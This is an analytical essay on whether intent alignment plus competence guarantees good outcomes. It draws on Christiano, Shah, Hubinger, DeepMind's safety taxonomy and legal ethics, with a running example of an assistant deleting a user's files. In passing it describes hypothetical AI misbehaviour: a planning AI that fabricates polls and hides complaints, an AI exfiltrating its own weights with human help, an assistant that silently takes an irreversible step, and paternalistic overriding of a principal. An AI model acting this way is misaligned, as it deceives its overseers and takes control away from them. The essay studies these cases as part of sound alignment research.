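# Does intent alignment promise good outcomes, or only that the AI is not the source of harm?

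## What intent alignment means and what it is said to guarantee

Many AI safety researchers hope to build intent alignment into advanced AI systems. An AI is intent aligned when it is trying to do what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants it to do. Paul Christiano put the idea in this form in his blog post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018).

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, but it may do so clumsily, and its principal may be foolish or cruel. Some researchers still make the sufficiency claim that an AI with both intent alignment and competence is enough for AI to go well. One objection is that people ask for things that harm themselves or others, and such an AI will deliver them. One reply concedes part of the claim and holds only that the AI will not be the source of the harm, whatever its principal does with it.

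The sufficiency claim can mean that intent alignment guarantees good outcomes (the outcome version), or only that it guarantees the AI will not be the source of harm (the source version).

An example shows how the two versions differ. Mara runs a business and has an AI assistant that looks after her files. She tells it to delete a folder that holds the only copy of her accounts, and she incurs a tax penalty of 20,000 euros as a result. The principal here is Mara, the user, not the company that developed the assistant. If the assistant was aligned and competent, the penalty is a counterexample to the outcome version. It is a counterexample to the source version only if the loss came from the assistant rather than from Mara, and the example doesn't include enough detail to tell.

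### Christiano's definition

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator (his word for the principal), H, when “A is trying to do what H wants it to do”. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misread an instruction, guess wrongly about what H wants on a given day, miss a side effect, or foresee one without realising that H would mind. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because he uses the word for motives, not knowledge or ability, so knowing everything about H would reduce the assistant's mistakes without making them more aligned.

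Christiano intends the definition *de dicto*, where A aims at whatever fits the description "what H wants", rather than *de re*, where A aims at the particular thing H in fact wants. Suppose A goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano calls this A aligned. He thinks the de re reading could also be defended, but he likes it less because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

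If an assistant deletes Mara's folder because it wrongly believes she has finished with it, it has made a serious mistake but, like the apple buyer, is still aligned.

Christiano says an aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when it decides whether to ask her a question. It should weigh how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its current guess and how annoying the question would be. When the choice is between apples and oranges, the stakes are low and asking may not be worth the interruption. When the AI is about to permanently delete a set of accounts, asking is worth it, at least if the AI knows what is in the folder. But the AI may misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt H, and so fail to ask a question it should have asked. Christiano treats this as another error that an aligned AI can make.

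Christiano admits that two parts of the definition are imprecise. The first is “trying”, because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He warns against inferring the motive from the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that each human is trying to maximise it. The second is “what H wants”, which he considers even more problematic. In the discussion that followed the post, he explained that he meant a hard-to-define idealisation of H's wishes rather than what H wants at the moment. He argued that ordinary English already contains a mild version of this idealisation. If someone trying to help you get what you want fails to notice or mention a consideration that would have completely changed your mind, we would normally say that they made a mistake.

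Whether deleting the folder serves Mara depends on how far we idealise “what Mara wants”. Deleting it serves her if the phrase means just the deletion she asked for, but not if it means what she would want once she remembered that the folder held her only accounts, which a competent assistant would have found out. A more idealised reading makes the outcome version more plausible, since it removes many of the cases in which people get what they asked for and regret it, but it also gives the AI more licence to second-guess instructions. Christiano gave no rule for how far to idealise, and he regarded clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem.

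The term's history suggests what Christiano was worried about. He had earlier written of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He describes this as the problem of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's. One way to cope is to lock the AI in a secure box. Another is alignment, which avoids the difference in preferences in the first place. Christiano also described his definition as a solution to a principal–agent problem, the economist's term for what can go wrong when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. The danger in such a problem comes from the difference between the agent's interests and the principal's. Removing that difference does not address the separate problem of a principal whose own aims are bad.

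### Shah's split into motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, responded to the post by comparing two ways to divide the task of building an AI that does what we want. Researchers had usually divided it into specifying the behaviour we want (definition) and then getting a machine to produce it (optimisation). Shah read Christiano as dividing it instead into building an AI that is trying to do what we want (motivation) and making that AI capable enough to do it (competence).

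He preferred dividing the problem this way partly because he thought it isolates the urgent difficulty. An AI that tries to do what we want may well make mistakes, but he considered it much less likely to cause, say, human extinction. He allowed that it might still do so by building an unaligned successor. He also saw a human precedent for such an AI, since he could easily imagine a person who is honestly trying to help him, but not one who knows how to derive the optimal behaviour for his goals.

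Another of Shah's reasons was that he expected imperfect work to reduce safety more gradually under the split into motivation and competence than under the split into definition and optimisation. With definition and optimisation, a slight error in the definition can be ruinous, because a strong optimiser will push hard on exactly the part that is wrong. Shah invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. With motivation and competence, he expected incompetence to lead to small problems, and thought slightly worse motivation perhaps would not matter much. He acknowledged that this split is informal, whereas the older approach can draw on the mathematics of expected utility, and that hardly anyone had worked within the newer one.

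This argument has some force for errors, but it does not cover harms in which nobody errs. Suppose Mara's assistant correctly understood that she wanted the folder gone and deleted it cleanly. Its motivation and competence were both fine, yet the penalty still followed. Shah's split has no category for that loss, because he was dividing the problem of getting AIs to do what we want, and here the AI did what Mara wanted.

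There is also some doubt about whether the two parts can be cleanly separated. In the same discussion, a critic described an AI that imitates a helpful human and has access to an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks something that starts the oracle on a destructive plan. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation did not want the world destroyed and did not foresee that it would be. The critic replied that once the oracle starts on its plan, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what its principal wants. Shah then agreed that if one insisted on applying the split between competence and motivation to the whole system, it would fail on motivation. Christiano judged that the combination is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

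On that answer, whether an AI is aligned depends on its motives, where we draw its boundary, and the situations it will meet. This is awkward for a definition meant to be about motives alone, and it gives some support to critics who charge that any failure can be attributed to a lack of "competence".

### Hubinger's definitions and his implication

The closest thing to a proof of the sufficiency claim comes from Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, wanted to fix the meanings of a family of terms that his colleagues were using inconsistently. He arranged them in a diagram whose arrows are implications: solve the subproblems at the tail of an arrow and you should have solved the problem at its head, though not necessarily the other way round. Hubinger's last arrow is the one that matters here:

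intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment

The symbol ∧ means “and”. Each of the three terms has a definition.

An agent is *impact aligned* with humans if it does not “take actions that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic”. This is what Hubinger means by “alignment” when he uses the word alone.

An agent is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A later review of Hubinger's post quotes a definition of the behavioural objective as what an optimiser appears to be optimising for, or more formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring the goal that best explains observed behaviour. Hubinger uses the optimal policy to exclude mistakes, since it describes what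 the agent would do if it pursued its apparent goal perfectly.

An agent is *capability robust*, or competent, if it performs well on its behavioural objective even when inputs in deployment differ from those in training.

Hubinger justifies the arrow briefly. Intent alignment ensures that the behavioural objective is aligned with humans, and capability robustness ensures that the model pursues that objective effectively, so the model will always take aligned actions. A little notation shows how short the step is. Let π be the policy that the agent in fact follows and π* the optimal policy for its behavioural objective. Then:

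1. Intent alignment: π* contains no action that we would judge bad.
2. Capability robustness: π performs well on the objective for which π* is optimal.
3. Impact alignment: π contains no action that we would judge bad.

If “performs well” meant “performs perfectly, in the same way as π*”, then π and π* would be the same policy. Line 3 would follow from line 1 by substitution, and the agent's acceptability to humans would come entirely from line 1.

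Hubinger's implication holds only *almost* by definition because performing “well” falls short of performing “perfectly”. An assistant that looks after nearly all of Mara's files impeccably performs well by most standards, but the one folder it mishandles may be the accounts. The reviewer of Hubinger's post also found it unclear what counts as performing well. The reviewer argued that no agent can perform too well on arbitrary unfamiliar inputs, so the definition of capability robustness must assume some unstated limit on how strange the inputs can get. The reviewer gave the example of a human AI researcher with good intentions who is unwittingly building a dangerous, unaligned AI. The researcher seems intent aligned and is certainly not impact aligned. Hubinger's implication would then mean that the researcher lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense.

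Another objection concerns the word “intent”. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a July 2021 post, argues that Hubinger identifies the behavioural objective by looking at what the system actually accomplishes. That makes intent alignment “a fact about the actual impact of the system”, so it is hard to see why it should be separated from impact alignment. The post proposes defining intent alignment through the mesa-objective, which is the goal that a trained model itself represents and searches for ways to achieve, if it has one. Competence would then mean pursuing that goal well in unfamiliar settings.

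A commenter on that proposal explained that, without the repair, an observer who goes by behaviour alone can mistake a difference in motive for a lack of skill. Suppose an agent's behaviour in a set of experiments fits three different goals, X, Y and Z, and the agent then does badly at X in a new setting. It may have been pursuing Y all along, but we might conclude that it lacks competence at X, because the experiments were too few to tell the two goals apart.

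### Two meanings of one term

The repair brings Hubinger's definition closer to what people usually mean by intent, but it still differs from Christiano's. In both its original and repaired forms, Hubinger's definition counts an AI as intent aligned if ideal pursuit of its goal would be acceptable to humans, while Christiano's counts it as intent aligned if it is trying to serve its principal. The arguments below use both senses.

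Take the argument again with Christiano's definition in the first line:

1. The AI is trying to do what its principal wants.
2. The AI is competent, so it achieves what it is trying to do.
3. Therefore the AI does what its principal wants.

These premises do not by themselves support Hubinger's conclusion that the AI takes no action we would judge bad. The argument needs one more premise, that nothing the principal wants would require such an action. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, however faithful and capable the AI is. This premise is about people, so work on the AI's motives or abilities cannot make it true.

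How demanding the premise is depends on who “we” are, which Hubinger specifies only as “humans”. If “we” means the principal alone, and the principal's wants are thoroughly idealised, the premise is nearly trivially true, since people seldom condemn an action that gives them what they want on full reflection. But the premise is plainly false for some principals if “we” means people in general. A critic of Christiano and Shah gave the simplest case, in which an AI is aligned with Alice, and Alice sees something to gain by manipulating Bob. The AI's alignment will not stop her from using it to do so. Shah agreed that such problems exist, and thought it was mostly up to the humans to fix them.

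The two senses of intent alignment differ when the principal has bad aims. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses ways in which greater alignment can backfire, including the "bad principal problem", where the principal is "the actor with which an AI system is aligned". If that actor wants to misuse the system, making the system more aligned does harm because it helps the misuser. This problem can arise under Christiano's definition but not under Hubinger's, because an AI whose flawless behaviour would include helping someone to misuse it takes actions that we would judge bad, and so is not intent aligned.

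An AI can also be intent aligned in Hubinger's sense but not in Christiano's, so neither kind of intent alignment implies the other. For example, an AI that ignores Mara and only proves harmless theorems passes Hubinger's test because its ideal behaviour contains nothing that we would condemn, but it fails Christiano's because it is not trying to do what Mara wants.

Readers can easily miss this difference because both writers use the same phrase and pair it with some form of competence, and because the two senses agree in the everyday case of a decent principal with a sensible request. Someone who combines Christiano's definition with Hubinger's implication would conclude, without support from either author's text, that an AI that merely tries to do what it is told, and is good at it, will never act badly.

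Even Hubinger's conclusion does not guarantee good outcomes, because impact alignment is a condition only on the AI's actions, and the state of the world depends on much else. If Mara deletes the folder herself while the assistant is switched off, the penalty is just as large, but the assistant is still impact aligned. Two impact-aligned assistants might also serve companies that ruin each other in a price war without either assistant taking any single action that we would judge bad. Hubinger's wording covers what an agent does, but it is not obvious whether it covers a warning that the agent failed to give.

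### Which version the authors stated

It would be fair to call the source version a retreat if someone had first promised good outcomes and then, under pressure, promised only that the AI would not be the source of harm. Did any of the three promise good outcomes?

Christiano's 2018 post defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do “what H wants”, and it does not claim that alignment is enough for good outcomes. It comes near that claim only in its phrasing, when it describes the problem as getting an AI “to try to do the right thing”. The post sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right, but “the right thing” sounds more moral than “what H wants”, so a quick reader could conclude that an aligned AI pursues the good.

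In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said explicitly that AI could go badly in ways unrelated to alignment, though alignment is the danger he usually has in mind. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, a figure that takes into account the chance that alignment succeeds. He put the loss close to 100 per cent if alignment failed as badly as possible. He added that alignment accounts for only a minority of the ways in which humanity may fall short of its potential. On this view, solving alignment would not guarantee a good future.

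In the same conversation, he discussed when a harm should count as caused by AI. Suppose AI speeds up history so much that a nuclear war that might have taken hundreds of years to come about happens within a few. He told Filan that from outside it would look as though “our crazy AI started a nuclear war”, while people within the faster civilisation would see one coordination failure among many. He compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution, and allowed that this would be a reasonable way to count. So he recognised in 2021 that “AI caused it” can mean very different things, and he did not base a guarantee on any one meaning.

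Christiano defines AI alignment more broadly in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research he wanted to fund, as building AI systems that “robustly advance human interests”. Taken alone, this definition is the closest he comes to the outcome version, since an AI that helps Alice manipulate Bob advances human interests only in a strained sense. But the note then targets existential risk that AI causes through “irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory”, and leaves aside risks from AI interacting with other dangerous technologies. This focus on unintended effects caused by AI fits the source version. The note contains both versions, and Christiano does not choose between them.

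Hubinger's conclusion is a condition on the AI's conduct, so it is much closer to the source version than to a promise about the world, but it is stricter than the source version. Defenders of the source version hold that when a principal misuses a faithful AI, the principal is responsible for the harm. But under impact alignment, an action that we would judge catastrophic counts against the AI no matter who asked for it.

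The critic pressed Shah on whether people would use aligned AI wisely, and in particular whether they would stop to work out what is really valuable before acting on a vast scale. Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would be sufficient if humanity, and above all the people who operate the AIs, came to agree that this question is hard and needs an answer. If the operators did not agree, he was very pessimistic that the AI would take up the question on its own. His condition is a specific form of the premise missing from the argument above, that the principals want the right thing. He also suspected that he and the critic had been discussing different problems, since the critic had in mind making the future go well, while he had been talking about getting AIs to do what we want.

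In the texts discussed here, Christiano defined a problem and left the wider consequences open, Hubinger derived good conduct from a definition that already contained it, and Shah made good results conditional on good principals. None of them promised good outcomes unconditionally, so the source version does not retreat from anything they wrote. A reader can reach the unconditional outcome version by combining claims from different authors, but those claims do not fit together, and the source version is what remains once someone notices this. It is not quite a restatement of the three either, because it separates harms whose *source* is the AI from harms whose source is its principal and promises the absence of the first kind, a distinction that none of the original definitions makes.

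### Four variants of Mara's case

The story about the folder leaves out the facts that people's judgements are likely to depend on. Four variants add some of these facts. In each, Mara gives the order, the assistant deletes the only copy of the accounts, and the penalty is 20,000 euros.

- (a) The assistant warned Mara that this was the only copy, and she confirmed the order.
- (b) The assistant knew that it was the only copy and said nothing.
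- (c) The assistant had suggested the deletion in the first place.
- (d) The penalty falls on Mara's business partner.

Variant (a) is the clearest case of what can be called principal-caused harm, meaning harm to the principal or others that follows from an AI competently doing what its principal wanted. It is not misuse, because misuse means deliberately using an AI to cause harm, and Mara intended none. On an ordinary reading of "want", the assistant is competent and aligned in Christiano's sense, but the outcome is bad. Someone defending the outcome version here would have to say that Mara, on sufficiently deep reflection, did not want what she had just confirmed after a warning, and an assistant that acted on that theory would have to disobey her.

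In variant (b), whether the assistant was aligned depends on why it kept quiet. If it judged that Mara found such questions tiresome and surely had the matter in hand, it made the kind of error about interrupting that Christiano expects an aligned AI to make sometimes. If it expected that she would want to know and stayed silent anyway, it was not trying to do what she wanted with respect to asking, and it was not aligned. The folder, the order and the silence are identical in the two cases. Hubinger's definition is of limited help because it depends on whether we would judge a silent deletion to be a bad action. Most people probably would, but they would be objecting to the silence, since Mara ordered the deletion itself.

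In variant (c), the assistant suggested the deletion before anyone had ordered it. A suggestion is an action, so Hubinger's test applies to it directly. Christiano's test again depends on motive, so an assistant that proposed the deletion because Mara had complained about a full disk is aligned by that test, even if the proposal was careless. The variant also doesn't fit the picture in which a principal has wishes and an AI carries them out, because here the wish began with the AI.

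In variant (d), the deletion harms the partner, who gave no instructions. The "we" in Hubinger's definition can naturally include the partner, who would surely judge the deletion bad. Christiano's definition refers to Mara alone, so the partner's interests count only as far as she wants them to.

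## The case for counting only harms that come from the AI

In variant (a), Mara confirms the deletion after a clear warning and loses 20,000 euros. The outcome version fails here, but the source version may survive because the decision was hers. A sceptic will suspect that it survives only because its defenders have excluded the awkward cases. Its defenders need a reason to exclude them besides wanting to save the claim. Three separate reasons come from safety planning, research on conflict between AIs, and the ethics of acting on someone else's behalf. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

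### Different causes need different remedies

Counting only harms that come from the AI separates problems that need different solutions. If a hacker asks an AI to attack a power grid, the developer would do better to keep the hacker away from the AI than to make the AI more faithful. Vetting customers won't help, though, if the AI is deceiving its developer. A researcher who works on deception also needs to define success without having to solve hacking, and counting harms this way makes that possible.

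The AI company Google DeepMind plans its safety work in this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and the first author is the same Rohin Shah who split alignment into motivation and competence. Shah and his colleagues wanted each area to contain harms that similar measures could prevent, so they drew the boundaries by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks.

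| Area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. | Train the AI to refuse, monitor its use, restrict access and protect the model from theft. |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent. | Improve oversight and training, and limit and monitor what the AI can do in case training fails. |
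| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the AI did not know that it would. | Make the AI more capable, check its actions before they take effect, deploy it in stages and keep it out of extreme-stakes settings. |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AIs, and changing one person's behaviour or one AI would not have prevented it. | Develop new norms and institutions, often specific to the problem. |

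Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. Under their more precise definition, an AI's behaviour is misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the AI or its training, even if the AI could not put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the AI's surroundings. For example, if an AI makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told the AI about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

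The best practical argument for the source version rests on this definition. According to Shah and colleagues, misalignment is a property of the AI itself, so an evaluator can assess it by examining only the AI, at least for specific inputs. To assess misuse, mistakes or structural risks, the evaluator must also examine the setting in which people use the AI. A developer can therefore hope to gather evidence about misalignment before release. To promise good outcomes, it would also have to know everything its customers will want, which it cannot examine in advance.

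However, the paper gives the source version less support than its defenders might like. DeepMind's researchers warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. They also leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because these are hard for a developer to address and often need a bespoke approach, not because the harms are someone else's fault. They consider governance at least as important as the technical work. Their choice of what to work on doesn't settle which harms count against the AI, so the source version needs a further argument.

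Mara's case shows how much the classification depends on the developer's intent. Her loss is tiny compared with the harms to humanity that the paper mainly addresses, but Shah and colleagues mean their areas to apply to harms from AI in general. In variant (b), the assistant knew that the folder held the only copy and said nothing. Suppose its developer wanted it to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, which the paper lists among the design choices that could make AI safer. The developer would not endorse the reason for the assistant's silence, so the silence is misalignment. Now suppose the developer sells a bare tool meant to execute file commands without comment. This developer would endorse the reason, so the silence is not misalignment. Mara gave the same order and lost the same money in both cases, and she may not have known what the developer intended.

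Variant (a) fits none of the four areas if the developer wants a user's confirmed order to be final. It is not misuse, because Mara meant no harm. The assistant is not misaligned, because the developer endorses its reason for deleting the folder. It also made no mistake, because it knew what it was destroying. The loss is not a structural risk either, because Mara could have prevented it by changing her mind. Variant (d) is misuse if Mara wanted her business partner to pay the penalty and the developer would have objected. If she gave her partner no thought, (d) is as hard to classify as (a).

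One problem is that the definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended, not on the user's interests. OpenAI's definition of misalignment is broader and also refers to human values, while the researcher Richard Ngo has criticized the distinction between misuse and misalignment itself. Relying on the developer's intent also has the odd result that a harm the developer intended doesn't count as misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because all three definitions require that the developer did not intend it.

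A defender of the source version can reply that the scheme exists to help people choose remedies, so a harm without a label is no great problem as long as they can find a remedy for it. The obvious remedies in Mara's case are a backup, an undo button or a day's delay before permanent deletion. None of these changes the AI's motives, which fits the source version. But the developer would have to build them, so sorting harms by remedy does not show that preventing this one was up to Mara.

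### A narrow claim can still be false

A more serious worry is that the source version is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can blame the principal for any bad result after the fact. A narrow claim can avoid this problem if its defenders decide which harms would count as coming from the AI before they look for examples of them.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni counted only harms that come from the AI when they studied conflict between AIs in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts published in 2022 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. They wanted to know whether reducing such conflict takes separate technical work or whether intent alignment would already take care of it. They set aside conflict that the AIs' principals endorse, because preventing it means keeping people from wanting to start conflicts, while technical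 changes to the AIs mostly make sense for preventing conflict that the principals do not want.

A conflict is "unendorsed" if the principal would not have endorsed it on reflection at the time of the AI's deployment. The timing matters because a principal might come to approve of a conflict later, perhaps because the AI persuaded her. If she would have rejected it at deployment, it is still unendorsed, so her later agreement can't move a failure out of scope. The phrase "on reflection" is less helpful because it brings back the question of how far to idealise what people want, which will make some cases hard to judge.

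Clifton and colleagues then draw a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. The failure here is unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned AGIs, and it requires both of the following:

1. The AIs lack some ability that cooperation requires, or they have misunderstood their principals' preferences about cooperation.
2. Consulting the principals does not prevent the conflict.

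Write U for unendorsed conflict, L for the lack of an ability, M for the misunderstanding and F for the failure of consultation. With ∨ meaning "or", the tree is then:

U → (L ∨ M) ∧ F

Either L or M can lead to unendorsed conflict, but only in combination with F. M includes misjudging how bad a particular conflict would be for the principal, or how the principal would want to think through a complicated bargaining problem.

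An intent-aligned AI may seem unlikely to fight against its principal's wishes, since we would expect it to ask before doing anything as irreversible as starting a destructive conflict. The authors accept this as a reason for doubt, but they still think consultation could fail. They want researchers to work on keeping AIs from locking in bad commitments early, and on keeping AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining from becoming corrupted. Asking the principal may achieve little if she relies on bad advice from an AI when she answers.

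In an invented example, Mara's assistant is negotiating with a supplier's assistant over an unpaid bill. Mara's assistant commits to paying no more than 6,000 euros, and the supplier's commits to suing for anything less than 8,000. Each is trying to get its principal a good deal and expects the other to give way. Neither does, so the dispute goes to court and each side spends 5,000 euros on lawyers. If the court awards the supplier *x* euros, Mara pays *x* + 5,000 and the supplier keeps *x* − 5,000. Settling at *x* would have left both of them 5,000 euros better off. The conflict is costly in the authors' sense because everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome.

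The assistants were unable to avoid incompatible commitments (L), and they made commitments before asking anyone (F). The lawsuit is unendorsed if Mara, on reflection, would have rejected this gamble when she started using the assistant. It is outside the claim if she would have stood by an order to fight every bill to the end.

Clifton and colleagues conclude that intent alignment is not enough to prevent conflict that the AIs' principals don't endorse. Their argument is conceptual and shows that such conflict is possible, but not how common it would be. They also concede that intent-aligned assistants might later do much of the research on preventing it. Even so, they found ways for the AIs to fail after excluding everything that principals endorse.

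Their conclusion counts less clearly against the full sufficiency claim, which adds competence to intent alignment. They use Hubinger's division of the problem and treat the missing abilities as gaps in capability robustness. A defender could say that assistants which blunder into a lawsuit are not competent, so the claim was never about them. This answer is fair only if the defender said in advance which abilities competence includes. Clifton and colleagues specify those abilities for cooperation, then ask whether AIs would have them by default once intent alignment succeeded. The source version also needs a definition of "source" that someone could apply to Mara's folder before learning who lost money.

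### The principal's right to decide

If the assistant in variant (a) had refused to delete the folder, Mara would have kept her accounts and her 20,000 euros, but the assistant would have overruled her about her own files. Many people would object to that even if the assistant was right about the consequences. If the decision is Mara's to make, an AI doesn't wrong her by carrying it out.

Lawyers have a maxim for this, *volenti non fit injuria*, or "to a willing person, no wrong is done". A boxer who agrees to a fight has no complaint if a fair punch breaks his nose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg examined the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about whether the criminal law may protect people from themselves. He distinguished between setting back someone's interests and wronging them. Because the boxer consented, his opponent has not wronged him, but the broken nose still sets back his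 interests.

Mara consented, but she is still 20,000 euros poorer, so the outcome version still fails. Her consent supports the source version if "the source of harm" means the party that wronged her, but not if it means the party whose action caused the loss, because the assistant still deleted the folder.

Consent also has to be voluntary enough, and Feinberg thought ignorance, coercion and impaired judgement could all make it less so. He accepted what he called soft paternalism, which permits interference with a dangerous choice that isn't voluntary enough, or for long enough to find out whether it is. He rejected hard paternalism, which would override even a fully voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. He thought a choice should have to be more voluntary the larger the risk and the harder the harm would be to reverse. John Stuart Mill had given the classic example of a man about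 to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, we should let him.

In variant (a), the warning puts Mara in the position of the man who knows about the bridge. In variant (b), she agreed to have a folder deleted but not to lose her only accounts, so the maxim does not cover that loss. In variant (c), she accepted the assistant's suggestion, and her consent covers the loss only if she understood what she was accepting.

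An AI can cause harm by disregarding its principal's wishes. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that is helping to plan a city and settles on a single layout for every neighbourhood. The AI knows that most people wouldn't like the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. They classify this as misalignment. The deceit makes the case much worse than a refusal to delete a folder, but the AI acts for the same kind of reason that the refusing assistant would have had.

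Consent may explain why Mara has no complaint against the assistant, but whether someone who helps another person do something bad shares the blame is a separate question. Lawyers have long argued about it, because they too pursue other people's aims for them. In 1978 the legal scholar Murray Schwartz stated what has become known as the principle of nonaccountability, which holds that an advocate who keeps to the profession's rules is not legally, professionally or morally accountable for "the means used or the ends achieved" (quoted in Heffernan 1986, *The Moral Accountability of Advocates*). Schwartz denied this immunity to lawyers doing work other than advocacy.

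Heffernan distinguishes a lawyer who justifies her conduct, answering the charge that it was wrong, from one who denies accountability by saying she has no charge to answer. Schwartz compared this denial to a demurrer, a plea that the other side has no case even if its facts are correct. The source version resembles a demurrer because its defenders have to show only that questions about deleting Mara's accounts should go to Mara, whether or not deleting them was a good idea.

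Advocates have defended their immunity in two ways. Some say that their actions in court are not personally attributable to them. The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that a lawyer who lies to a judge commits a personal wrong, but that when a lawyer defeats a just claim by pointing out that it came too late, the wrong belongs to the legal system, which permits it and specifies how it works. Others say that judges and juries freely decide the result, so the advocate does not cause it. Heffernan rejects both defences and holds advocates accountable for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the claims they advance, though he allows that taking on a bad cause can sometimes be justified.

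Neither defence applies well to Mara's assistant. Unlike pleading a time limit, deleting a file is possible outside an institution, and no judge ruled on Mara's order before the assistant carried it out.

The best-known critic of nonaccountability is the philosopher David Luban. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he attacked it together with the principle of partisanship, which requires a lawyer to do everything within the law to help the client win. Lawyers often defend otherwise immoral acts by appealing to the value of the adversary system, in which each side has its own partisan. Luban called this the "adversary system excuse". According to Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, Luban found full partisanship justified only in defending people accused of crimes, and possibly in representing other poor or vulnerable clients against powerful institutions, where a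 zealous lawyer helps to even up the contest. In ordinary civil disputes, Luban thought the adversary system's only justification was the lack of a better system, which is too weak to excuse much.

Luban allowed that roles can matter. He proposed that someone who does a questionable thing as part of a job should justify the institution by the good it does, the role by its place in the institution, the obligation by its importance to the role, and the act by the obligation. His example was an aid worker who needs trucks from a local boss to take food to a starving village. She overhears the boss ordering a murder, and he threatens to withhold the trucks if she warns the victim. On Luban's account, the many lives the food will save can outweigh her duty to the victim.

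Luban's critics disagreed about whether he was too hard on lawyers or too easy on them. Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, defended the values of the adversary system while praising a later book by Luban. Wasserman thought Luban was too easy on lawyers. He observed that the aid worker's silence gets the trucks, whereas a single lawyer's silence hardly affects the legal system. In the Lake Pleasant case, a defendant told his lawyers about two murdered teenagers who were still officially missing, and the lawyers kept the secret while the families went on hoping. Luban justified their silence by the importance of confidentiality to criminal defence. Wasserman replied that criminal defence depends on a general *practice* of confidentiality, which would probably have survived a discreet tip to the authorities.

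The same reply could undermine any defence of Mara's assistant that appeals to the general value of obedient AI. Even if people need to be able to rely on their assistants, some obedient acts may still be blameworthy. But Wasserman's reply is weaker for AI in one respect. A lawyer can break a confidence once, whereas a developer usually gives many users the same model, so a tendency to overrule Mara would also affect other people in similar situations. This arguably makes the individual act much harder to separate from the general practice when the agent is an AI.

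Another difficulty is that assistants like Mara's rarely do anything like arguing in court. McMorrow and Scheuer, in *The Moral Responsibility of the Corporate Lawyer*, consider the theories behind nonaccountability "particularly weak" for transactional lawyers, who arrange business deals. An assistant that manages files and pays bills is more like these lawyers than like a courtroom advocate, and Schwartz himself would not have given transactional lawyers immunity.

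### Harm to people who did not consent

In variant (d), the penalty falls on Mara's business partner. The maxim applies only to the willing, and nobody asked the partner. Mara can give up only her own right to complain. *The adversary system excuse* (Luban, 2007) quotes a related view that Samuel Taylor Coleridge expressed in 1831, that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client, in conscience, has no right to do for himself. If Mara had no right to destroy accounts that her partner depended on, she could not give her assistant that right.

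A defender of the source version can still say that Mara wronged her partner and the assistant did not, but the argument from authority no longer supports this. That argument relied on the decision being Mara's to make, and in variant (d) the decision was at most partly hers.

The problem is worse when many people have AIs acting for them. The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that because people's intentions conflict, the intentions of AIs aligned with them will conflict too. These AIs would act too quickly for existing human methods of settling disputes, and an AI could not settle the disputes either, because the other parties would not have agreed to let it. The post concludes that only democratic procedures could win everyone's acceptance. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much people let their AIs do without approval,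 because disputes would move at human speed if the AIs had to wait for it.

Shah and colleagues would class most such harms as structural, because no single agent is at fault. Defenders of the source version can accept that label, but they would then have to accept that every AI could meet their standard while people suffered serious losses they never consented to.

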